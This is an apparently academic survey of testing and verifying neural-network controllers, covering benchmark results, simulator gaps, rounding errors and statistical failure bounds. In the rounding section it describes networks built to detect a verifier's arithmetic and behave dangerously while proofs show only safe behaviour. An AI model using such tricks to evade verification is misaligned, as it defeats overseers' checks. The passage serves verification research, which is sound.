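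Randomly generated scenes reveal common failures. The Go result is more surprising because it exposed a rare weakness in a program that seemed almost unbeatable.

### Guided search against random testing

Papers that present a new search tool often compare it with other guided tools, which doesn't show whether random runs would have done as well. The ARCH workshop's falsification category is a useful exception because its report includes a random baseline. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools that search for requirement violations in simulated systems. Each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

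Two of the systems have neural controllers. In one, a network holds a magnet at a target position, which the tester can change during the run. If the magnet is off by more than about three per cent, the network must bring it back within two seconds and keep it there for at least one. In the first version of the task, each team chooses its own format for the target changes, provided they are at least three time units apart. In the second, the target signal consists of exactly three constant segments. The table gives the average number of runs until a violation, counting successful attempts only.

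| Method | Free format | Three segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 39 | 277 |
| ARIsTEO | 25 (3 of 10 attempts) | 129 |
| ATheNA | 198 | 53 |
| ForeSee | 73 | 127 |
| GLLMPro | not entered | 158 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | 367 | 76 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | 15 | 146 |

All other entries succeeded in ten of ten attempts. With the free format, random testing beat three of the five guided methods. ARIsTEO, which searches on a fast approximation of the system, had a lower average than random testing, but that average excludes its seven failed attempts. Only Part-X, which divides the input space and concentrates on promising regions, was both faster than random testing and reliable. With three segments, every guided method beat random testing, by a factor of about two to five.

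This is probably because the failures are common. An average of 39 random runs implies that about 2.6 per cent of the inputs cause a violation, and an average of 277 implies about 0.4 per cent. When failures are common, random testing can find one in the runs that a guided search uses to learn about the system. The comparison is imperfect because the free format lets each team search a different set of inputs. ConBO-LS also works on all the requirements for a system at once, so its count is not directly comparable with the others.

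A small change in the requirement can make the same bug much harder to find. With a tolerance of about four per cent instead of three, and the free format, ForeSee needed an average of 326 runs instead of 73, and it failed in one of its ten attempts. ConBO-LS went from ten successes to none.

The other systems in the category, such as a car's automatic transmission and a line of five cars following each other, have conventional controllers but show the same pattern. The report includes results for random testing in the free format on 18 requirements, including the magnet's. For 12 of these, random testing found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 4 to 251 runs depending on the requirement. ATheNA, whose developers wrote a search target by hand for each requirement, needed more runs on almost all of the 12.

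Random testing never found a violation of two requirements. One is that the car with the automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Violating it takes close to full throttle and no braking throughout, which random inputs almost never produce. With the fixed input format, GLLMPro, which asks the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, found a violation on its first run in all ten attempts. CRLFal, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, took 31 runs on average. ARIsTEO and ATheNA also guide their search, but failed in all their attempts.

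The second neural controller regulates a steam condenser with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run. Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, reports that the tool FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after 45 runs on average. No tool found a violation in 2026, but FReaK did not take part that year.

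FReaK is also the best example of proof methods helping a search. It fits a simple model to the simulated runs, uses CORA to compute that model's reachable set, and uses an integer program to find the run in that set that comes closest to a violation. It then tries this run on the real simulator and refits the model if the run is safe. On the magnet with the free format, it needed two runs on average, compared with 39 for random testing.

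These figures have weaknesses. The teams run their own experiments, and some tune their tools for each requirement. In 2025 nobody had tried random testing in the free format on the steam condenser, or on the magnet with the looser tolerance, so a success there could mean either that the tool searched well or that violations were easy to find. The organisers rerun the submitted inputs to confirm the violations, but their checker rejected several from ARIsTEO and ATheNA on the magnet. Khandait reports that a manual inspection found them correct and that the organisers had no time to find the fault in the checker.

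Julian and Kochenderfer provide a rare direct comparison between random testing and an exhaustive check. They used a network with 150 neurons to control a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The network chooses between pushing left, pushing right and coasting. They divided the car's states into about 341,500 cells and checked which actions the network can take in each.

| Method | Actions found over all cells | Time |
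|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 173 s |
| ReluVal, a verifier | 344,127 | 73 s |
| Reluplex, a verifier | 344,130 | 16 hours |

Random sampling missed one action, which ReluVal found in less than half the time sampling took. Reluplex reported three more actions, but they were spurious because they occur just outside the cells and disappear with a stricter numerical tolerance. On a network this small, the exhaustive check was better and faster, but its results depended heavily on the choice of verifier.

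The same study shows how random disturbances can hide a failure in the closed loop. In 10,000 simulations, random pushes on the car did not change the longest time it took to reach the goal, however strong they were, because they cancel out over time. When the push always opposed the car's acceleration, the car reached the goal in every simulation only if the push was weaker than half the car's maximum force. The proof covered pushes up to a quarter of the maximum.

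We cannot infer from bug-finding papers how often neural controllers fail, because a search that finds a spectacular failure is usually easier to publish than one that finds nothing. Researchers also choose systems on which their tools work, and the competition deliberately keeps benchmarks that are known to fail. Apart from KataGo, which many Go players use, the failing controllers described here are benchmarks, research models or prototypes. The published cases show that particular controllers fail in ways that a good average score or a few thousand ordinary test runs did not reveal.

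## Do results about the model hold for the real machine?

Every verdict of "verified" or "falsified" applies to a written model, which consists of equations of motion, a rule for when the network acts, and a copy of the network. Two tools that model the same controller under different conventions can therefore reach opposite verdicts and both be correct.

### One pendulum, opposite verdicts

The competition's single pendulum starts leaning 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and may be falling outwards at up to 0.2 radians per second. The network applies a torque $u$, and the angle $\theta$ obeys

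$$\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8u$$

After half a second the angle must be between 0 and 1, and it must stay there for the next half second.

| Convention | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The network holds each command for 0.05 s while the pendulum moves continuously | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach: verified |
| The network acts continuously | immrax: falsified |
| The pendulum moves in Euler steps of 0.05 s | Akinwande and colleagues: the claim does not hold |

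A simpler plant shows why holding the command matters. Suppose $\dot x = u$ and the network commands $u = -x$. The state starts at 1 and must fall to 0.6 within half a second. If the network acts continuously, the state after half a second is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$, so the claim is false. If the network holds each command for 0.05 seconds, the state shrinks by 5 per cent per period, and the claim is true:

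$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$$

The held command is based on the last reading, when the state was larger, so it pushes harder than a continuous controller would. The pendulum's network probably benefits in the same way, since the run that refutes the continuous version reaches the permitted angles too late. Holding can also make the loop diverge. With a control period of 2.5 seconds, the simple controller would multiply the state by −1.5 each period.

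The Euler rule changes the pendulum itself. It computes each new angle from the old velocity, so a push affects the velocity one step later and the angle two steps later. Suppose that the network and gravity together produce a constant acceleration $a$. From the least favourable starting state, the angle after half a second is

$$1.275 + 0.125\,a \;\text{ (exact)} \qquad\qquad 1.275 + 0.1125\,a \;\text{ (ten Euler steps)}$$

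With $a = -2.3$, the exact angle of 0.988 is allowed, but the Euler angle of 1.016 is not. The real acceleration varies, but a delay of this kind can invalidate any claim that holds by a small margin.

Two claims about the cart on a spring also hold in continuous time but fail under the Euler rule, which makes the cart swing ever wider. In continuous time, if the cart starts in the middle of its initial set and the actuator does nothing, after five seconds its position is 0.21 and its velocity is −0.85. The goal region covers positions from −0.1 to 0.2 and velocities from −0.9 to −0.6, so the network only has to correct the motion slightly. Under the Euler rule, the same cart ends up at position 1.51 with velocity −2.21, and the actuator is much too weak to bring it back to the goal region.

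Of the three conventions, sample-and-hold is closest to how a digital controller works. But the pendulum benchmark also assumes that the network computes each command instantly, while a real computer takes time. If a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes a claim false, a proof of it is weak evidence about a real pendulum. An engineer would want to prove a stricter claim, with a margin larger than such effects.

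### Mistakes in the written model

Conventions at least appear in the problem statement. Errors in the statement are harder to notice, and a tool cannot detect them because it analyses whatever model it is given.

The 2026 competition report gives contradictory results for immrax on the attitude control benchmark, which is listed as falsified in the table and verified in the text. The benchmark's wording may be the cause. It specifies that the system should not reach an unsafe set, then asks participants to show that "the above specification does not hold". Someone who took this literally might enter a successful proof as a falsification. However, Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control in their discussion as a benchmark where continuous feedback can change the outcome, which fits the table better than the text.

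The description of VerticalCAS gives the advised climb and descent rates as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The unit must be feet per minute, which makes the rate 25 feet per second. An aircraft descending at 19.5 feet per second would reach that climb rate in about five seconds and then stop accelerating. If the target were 1,500 feet per second, the aircraft would still be accelerating at the end of the ten-second horizon.

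For the two smaller cart controllers, Sasaki and colleagues give the command as 11 times the network's output. For the one with sigmoid neurons, Akinwande and colleagues instead give 22 times the output, minus 11. If the output neuron is also a sigmoid, its value lies between 0 and 1, so the first formula would never produce a negative command, while the second would range from −11 to 11.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the mismatch between the quantities in a problem and the numbers a network handles the embedding gap. They also criticise the standard file formats. ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition, and refers to other software for the details of some operations. Two programs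 can therefore read the same file and compute slightly different functions. When Akinwande and colleagues converted the competition's networks for immrax, they checked that the outputs agreed to within $10^{-4}$. That is close enough for most purposes, but immrax still analysed a slightly different network.

### Counterexamples that are not real

A spurious counterexample is a violation that occurs in the analysis but not in the system itself. It can come from an over-approximation, a learned model that replaces part of the system, or an inaccurate simulator.

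The first kind is easy to recognise. In the earlier example with the command $u = -\max(0, x)$, a tool that loses the link between state and command might report a violation in which the state −1 leads to −2. Running the network at −1 gives the next state −1, so the reported violation is not real. The claim remains undecided, because another starting state might still violate it.

If a surrogate produced the candidate, the tool has to replay it on the system the surrogate replaces, as FalConN and FReaK do. A generated camera image can't be replayed exactly, because a real camera at the same position may never record that image.

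A simulator's own errors are harder to detect because the simulator is usually the most accurate model available. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each failing test in three simulators and counts a failure as a true defect only if it occurs in all three. This filters out failures caused by an error in one simulator but not those caused by an error all three share, and it can discard a real failure that only one simulator models correctly.

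Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, check whether a failure found in simulation also occurs on real sensor data. They describe the failure scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and search a labelled dataset for recordings that match it. If the system also fails on those recordings, the synthetic images did not cause the failure. However, a recording cannot react to the controller. If the controller brakes, the next recorded image still shows the view from a car that did not, so the method tests single decisions better than whole runs.

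### How often do simulated failures recur on a real vehicle?

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures on a test track. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The scenario could vary how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's.

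They ran 1,294 simulations in a digital copy of the track, and about 2 per cent violated the condition. They then chose seven cases and repeated each several times on the real track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was clearly informative. If the six unsafe runs had been spread at random over all 23, the probability of five or more falling among the eight runs of the unsafe cases would be below 1 per cent. But eight runs are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. Five of them failed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and nine tenths.

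Individual runs differed widely from their simulations. One case with a simulated minimum distance of 5.85 metres came within 1.94 metres on the track. A case from the "clearly safe" group came within 2.79 metres, only 29 centimetres above the limit. Five runs of another case had minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres. Part of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

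To separate such effects from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual conditions of four track runs and simulated each run again five times under those conditions. They compared the car's trajectories with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two trajectories in space or time. A trajectory that is one metre off at one point, or one second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The real and simulated trajectories were 5 to 11 apart on average. The five simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 apart, because the driving software did not behave identically each time.

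In principle, this metric can turn a simulated result into a guarantee about the track. If the real distance to the pedestrian could be up to 5 metres smaller than the simulated one, a simulated distance above 7.5 metres would guarantee the required 2.5. The largest minimum distance simulated in the seven cases was only 5.95 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is good enough to find useful tests but not to derive guarantees.

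They also traced the causes of the six unsafe runs on the track. In four, the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They do not report whether the simulated failures had the same causes, so a failure that recurred on the track may have had a different cause there.

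*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar rate. The researchers rebuilt two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times with a real vehicle. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 73 per cent of runs, and it failed to avoid a speeding scooter during a left turn in 60 per cent. The researchers consider this definitive evidence that their scenarios reveal physical risks. The tests do show that the vehicle has trouble with these two situations, even at reduced speed. But they included no scenarios that were safe in simulation, so they do not show how well the simulator separates dangerous situations from harmless ones.

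Both experiments mainly measure how many simulated failures are real, but anyone who relies on a safety proof or a clean simulation needs to know how many real failures the model misses. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports a small physical test that applied the same disturbances to a navigating robot in simulation and in reality. In 28 cases the simulated robot behaved well but the real one left its permitted area. Together with the reported recall of 0.6744, this implies 86 real failures, so the simulation missed about a third of them.

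A single success measure can also hide a large difference between the model and the machine. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated car under a learned controller with a real test car in a J-turn, a manoeuvre that reverses the car's heading. Both complete the rotation. The simulated car turns at up to 208 degrees per second, in a burst of about 1.3 seconds, while the real car never exceeds 40 degrees per second and so needs at least 4.5 seconds for half a turn. Both would satisfy a specification that only required the car to end up facing the other way, but they move so differently that a result about spins or rollovers could not carry over to the real car.

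Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Most try to reduce the difference, for example by making scenes or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. They warn that tests in a more realistic simulator do not necessarily give the same verdicts as tests with a real car.

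Whether a simulator is good enough also depends on what is being tested. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning or control but not perception, because lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. Most crashes in the racing-car study likewise came from reflections that the scanner model left out.

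### Rounding

The model also differs from the machine in its arithmetic. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The order of operations then affects the result:

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad 10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 0$$

In the second calculation, $-10^8 + 1$ needs more digits than the format has, so the computer rounds it back to $-10^8$.

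*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$. On the real numbers, its output never falls as its input rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.0000029 gives 0.93749994. The exact denominator for the second input is about 16.0000029, which the computer rounds up to about 16.0000038. The denominator therefore grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the quotient falls.

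Errors of this size rarely matter in a stable loop. If each step halves the previous error and adds a new one of $10^{-7}$, the total stays below $2 \times 10^{-7}$, thousands of times smaller than even CartPole's tolerance of 0.001. Rounding is more dangerous when a network makes a discrete choice. VerticalCAS issues the advisory with the highest of nine scores, so if two scores are almost equal, rounding can determine whether it advises a climb or a descent.

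An attacker can also exploit rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate verified results, and that someone free to choose the network's weights can make CROWN, the bounding method behind CROWN-Reach and immrax, return wrong results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. For example, a few neurons could compute the sum above, and the rest of the network could behave well if the result is 1 and dangerously if it is 0. In exact real arithmetic the result is always 1, so a proof covers only the good behaviour.

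All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to these networks. Some verifiers control their own rounding errors, for example by using interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards. This guarantees that the computed bounds contain the network's exact output, a property that Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would require the bounds to contain whatever the deployed computer outputs, and they argue that such bounds are significantly harder to compute. These attacks assume that someone has built the network to deceive, so they do not show that any published proof about an ordinary controller is wrong.

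One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs. To test how well general software verifiers can do this, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each had a property they already knew to be true or false, either because they had checked every possible input or because they had constructed the program so that the answer was certain.

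On average, eight leading verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying the code for functions such as tanh made almost no difference. Even the smallest controllers in the competition have several layers, and a closed-loop proof must cover the plant and dozens of runs of the network.

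Most of the tools became much better between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. For now, an engineer can prove properties of an idealised network, run a much weaker check on the real code, or use a network that computes with integers, which avoids floating-point rounding.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to apply the same kind of proof to AI systems far more capable than a cruise controller. In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. Like every closed-loop proof, this proof holds only relative to its world model.

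Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such a world model is out of reach for the problems that matter most. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving a molecule is harmless to people would require knowledge of the human body far beyond current science. He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

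Defenders of the approach accept many of these limitations but draw a different conclusion. They argue that formal methods are rare today because proofs take so much expert labour, and that AI systems will soon be much better at mathematics. They also expect more powerful adversaries, against whom testing is a weaker defence. Better provers would help with the computations that now end in "unknown", but they would not make a world model more accurate, which is Dickson's main point.

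The case for trusting results about a model is relatively strong for neural-network controllers. A car or a quadrotor has known equations of motion and few state variables, so the objections drawn from biology do not apply. The remaining concern is the size of the error in the equations. A proof can allow for this error by adding a disturbance that may take any value within a fixed range. The proof then covers every machine whose error stays in that range.

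The competition benchmarks hardly use this option. Among those with equations of motion, only the unicycle has such a disturbance. It changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001 metres per second squared, which can move the vehicle by half a centimetre over the ten-second horizon. In the cruise-control benchmark, the deceleration from air drag alone can reach several hundred times the unicycle's disturbance, and the benchmark treats the drag formula as exact.

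A larger error range would make the proof more relevant but harder to complete. Engineers would also have to show that the real error stays within that range, and measurements can show this only for the conditions tested. The scanner that reported no obstacle when its beam hit a reflective wall was wrong by metres, and a range based on tests in an ordinary corridor would not have included that error. Counterexamples also depend on the model, but they are easier to confirm because one run on the machine can be enough. Safe runs, however many there are, can't prove that the model's error will always stay within its limits.

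## What does a search that finds no bug show?

A search that finds no violation can put an upper bound on how often the controller fails, but it does not prove the safety claim. The bound depends on how the tester chose the runs.

### Random runs and the 3/n bound

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of all the runs it will make in use, and a tester draws $n$ independent runs from the same conditions. The probability that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result:

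$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in less than 1 per cent of runs. The 95 per cent describes the test rather than the controller, since a controller that fails in 1 per cent of runs or more would pass at most about one such test in 20.

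For a target of one failure in a million runs, the tester needs three million clean runs. On one processor, these take about eight hours at a hundredth of a second per simulation, or almost six years at a minute each. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. Even at the target rate, 10,000 vehicles that each make 100 runs a day would average one failure a day.

As with finding failures by random runs, the bound does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network.

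*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) builds a test of this kind into training. The method trains a controller on a set of scenarios, checks it on new random ones, and adds any violations to the training set. If the check finds none, the violation probability is at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, which takes 459 clean runs by the formula above. The method then enlarges the region of starting states and repeats.

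The first region came from a mathematical stability proof for a simplified linear model. The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the first for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times the volume for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Both increases correspond to a region about 1.57 times as wide in each direction. Controllers from four standard reinforcement-learning methods violated the constraints in 2.55 to 54.05 per cent of scenarios, although their training had converged.

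Some controllers passed the check but failed later. The pole controller from the first training stage, trained without noise, could not stabilise the pole in a later test. Neither of the two quadrotor controllers from that stage could complete its course in a more detailed simulator. The 1 per cent bound held only for the original simulator and region.

The stated confidence also applies only to one test of one finished controller. A controller that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a 1 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If a training program tested 50 such controllers in turn, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent. Curcio and colleagues use fresh scenarios for every check, which is necessary, but each check is another chance for a faulty controller to pass by luck unless the test accounts for the number of attempts.

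### Guided search and changed conditions

The bound does not apply to a guided search, because each run is chosen based on the results of earlier ones. Ten thousand guided runs may all lie in one corner of the initial set and leave the rest untested. For example, someone who ran only ConBO-LS on the competition's magnet controller with the looser tolerance would have seen thousands of runs without a violation, although ForeSee found some.

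If a guided search tool usually finds a certain type of bug in similar systems, a search that finds none is some evidence that the controller doesn't have that type of bug, but it doesn't give a failure probability.

Conditions can also change after deployment. If no scenario becomes more than $r$ times as likely as it was in testing, the failure probability grows at most $r$-fold. For $r = 10$, a bound of 0.3 per cent from 1,000 clean runs becomes 3 per cent. If the new conditions include scenarios that could never occur in the test, no such $r$ exists and this bound does not apply. Retraining the network also resets the count of clean runs to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

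### Recovering a probability from guided runs

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous conditions and then correct for having done so. Suppose an aircraft meets a strong gust in one run out of 10,000 and fails in a tenth of those runs, so that the failure probability is one in 100,000. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester would almost certainly see no failure. Now suppose that half of the 1,000 runs have a gust by design, while the other half follow ordinary conditions. About 50 runs will fail. Gusts are now about 5,000 times as common as in use, so each failure counts for only 0.0002 of a run:

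$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.00001$$

A run's weight is its probability under the conditions of use divided by its probability under the tester's sampling rule. Adding the weights of the failing runs and dividing by the total number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the true failure probability, as long as the sampling rule can produce every run that might fail.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn this estimate into an upper bound. They always draw a share $1-\alpha$ of the runs from the ordinary conditions, which keeps every weight below $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With $N$ runs, an average weighted failure $\bar Z$ and a sample variance $\hat V$, the failure probability is, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most

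$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

They tested it on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller, using a million runs and a confidence of 99.9999 per cent. The bound on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain random runs. The true value, estimated from 100 million runs, was about 0.0137. The improvement is small, and failures were not rare in this test, at about one in every 73 runs.

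If the guided search finds no failure, only the third term of the bound remains. For 95 per cent confidence and $\alpha = 0.5$, it is about $17/N$, almost six times the bound from the same number of random runs without a failure. Guiding the search therefore helps to estimate the failure rate when it finds failures, but gives a weaker guarantee than random testing when it finds none.

For very rare failures, even choosing a good sampling rule is hard, and rare-event simulation gets there in stages. One simple version uses a series of thresholds, each closer to failure than the last. If 30 per cent of runs pass each threshold among those that passed the one before, nine thresholds lead to an event with probability

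$$0.3^9 \approx 0.00002$$

At each stage the algorithm keeps the runs that came closest to failing, changes them slightly, and accepts or rejects each change to keep the sample in the right proportions. It needs about a thousand runs per change, although the event occurs only once in 50,000 runs.

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replace the thresholds with a gradually increasing penalty, follow gradients towards failure, and train a network that makes successive stages easier to compare. One of their test cases is a neural controller with two layers of 16 neurons for a version of the hill-climbing car. Ivanov and colleagues had used Verisig to prove that, when the car starts at rest, this controller reaches a total reward of at least 90 from every starting position in a certain range.

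Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, which the proof did not cover. Fifty million plain simulations gave an estimated failure probability of 0.000016. Their method estimated it with 101,000 simulations, with a typical error of 31 per cent over ten trials. The same number of plain simulations would produce 1.6 failures on average, and about one such test in five would produce none.

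Plain sampling had a typical error of 49 per cent in the ten trials, but theory predicts about 79 per cent, so the low figure was probably luck. Two other staged methods did worse here, with errors of 62 and 74 per cent. The failure region has a very irregular shape, which makes it hard to explore with small changes. On a rocket landing in random wind, however, the new method had an error of about 10 per cent, compared with 105 per cent for plain sampling.

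The same study compared two neural controllers that drive a simulated racing car from images. Their average rewards were almost identical, 903 and 899, but the first failed, meaning it received a very low reward, between two and three times as often. The failure probabilities were about 0.000025 for the first and 0.0000095 for the second. These reference values are based on only about 50 and 19 failures in two million simulations of each controller.

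All these estimates can miss a whole region of failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on an example with two variables and three failure regions. A standard sampling model missed the third region, and its estimate of the failure probability was clearly biased. The formula for the weights is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single set of runs that never enters a region gives no sign that the region exists. Sampling rules that place more probability far from the known failures reduce this risk.

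### Coverage measures

A tester who finds no bugs often wants to know how much of the system the search has tested. For a neural network, the simplest measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. It resembles line coverage in ordinary software testing, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed.

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. In the limiter network from earlier, $y = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$, the single input $x = 2$ activates both neurons and gives 100 per cent coverage. If the specification requires the output to be either 0 or 1, this test passes, but $x = 0.5$ gives 0.5, which is not allowed. Testing every combination of active neurons is stricter but quickly becomes impossible, since 192 neurons have up to $2^{192}$ combinations.

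There is also evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. In 2020 Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests that increased it and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. They tested networks on their own, without a plant, so the study is only indirect evidence about closed loops.

For a closed loop, a tester can instead divide the states or starting conditions into cells and count how many the runs have visited. With ten ranges per variable, a quadrotor with 12 state variables has $10^{12}$ cells, so its coverage will always be close to zero. Even full coverage can miss behaviour inside a cell, as random sampling did in Julian and Kochenderfer's comparison with verifiers. Coverage measures are useful for spotting untested conditions, such as night driving. There is only weak evidence that high coverage predicts few undiscovered bugs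 in closed loops.

Random testing allows a better-founded estimate, using a method that biologists apply to undiscovered species. If a tester sorts failures by type, the probability that the next run shows a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. With two such types in 10,000 runs, the probability is about 0.0002. Like the 3/n bound, this estimate requires test runs that are representative of the conditions of use.

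### Sets that contain a new run with a stated probability

Statistical methods can also produce a reachable set. In the usual one, conformal prediction, the tester compares a prediction of how the system will move with new runs, called calibration runs, and records the largest error in each.

Suppose a tester has 100 calibration runs and a new run comes from the same distribution. The new run's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 errors, so the probability that it exceeds all the others is 1/101, just under 1 per cent. If the tester enlarges the predicted set by the largest of the 100 calibration errors, the set contains the whole new run with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This holds for any plant, controller and prediction, although a bad prediction produces a large set.

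The 99 per cent is an average over all the calibration samples that the tester might have drawn, and any one sample may give a set that covers fewer runs. Since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the set misses fewer than 3 per cent of new runs, which is the 3/n bound again.

In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) combine conformal prediction with linear bound propagation. They train an encoder network to translate the plant's state into a longer list of numbers that changes almost linearly over time. A linear controller works on these numbers, and a second network translates them back. A tool then has to bound only two networks, however long the horizon, because all the steps in between are linear. The resulting set of reachable states is sound for the learned model but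 not for the plant, so they enlarge it using the errors from 100 calibration runs.

| System | State variables | Steps | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.3 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11 s |
| Swimmer with 13 links | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21 s |

On the quadcopter, an earlier method from the same group took 2,153 seconds and gave a set nearly three times as wide per variable. That method uses network verification without the statistical step. The times in the table exclude encoder training.

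The swimmer is a long simulated chain of links, and its 400 steps are eight times the longest horizon in a full competition proof. But the set is loose: its reported volume corresponds to a box about three units wide in each variable, with angles in radians, compared with about 0.03 for the quadcopter. A set that wide could rule out few collisions, and the study reports coverage for the swimmer without claiming safety. The guarantee also covers only the linear controller, which follows runs recorded from a network trained by reinforcement learning, and not the network itself.

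### How such a guarantee differs from a proof

| Result | What it covers | What it assumes | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop proof | every starting state and disturbance in the model | correct equations and error ranges | 12 state variables, 50 control periods, up to 500 neurons in the competition |
| Clean random runs | all but a fraction of about $3/n$ of runs | independent runs from the conditions of use | any system that a tester can run often enough |
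| Importance sampling | the failure rate | known probabilities, and a search that has reached the main failure regions | image-based racing controllers |
| Conformal set | a new run, with a stated probability | calibration runs and new runs from the same distribution | 28 state variables, 400 steps |

A statistical guarantee can allow failures in a small fraction of the inputs, and that fraction can span most of every variable's range. In a box with 12 variables, a smaller box that spans 68 per cent of each range has about 1 per cent of the volume, because $0.68^{12} \approx 0.01$. A controller could fail everywhere in the smaller box and still meet a 1 per cent bound. A proof for the whole box would rule this out.

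The difference between a statistical bound and a proof matters most when an adversary chooses the conditions. Millions of games against normal opponents without a failure would have given a tiny bound on KataGo's failure rate but no protection against the adversary trained to beat it. A proof that holds for every disturbance in a range also covers the worst one in that range.

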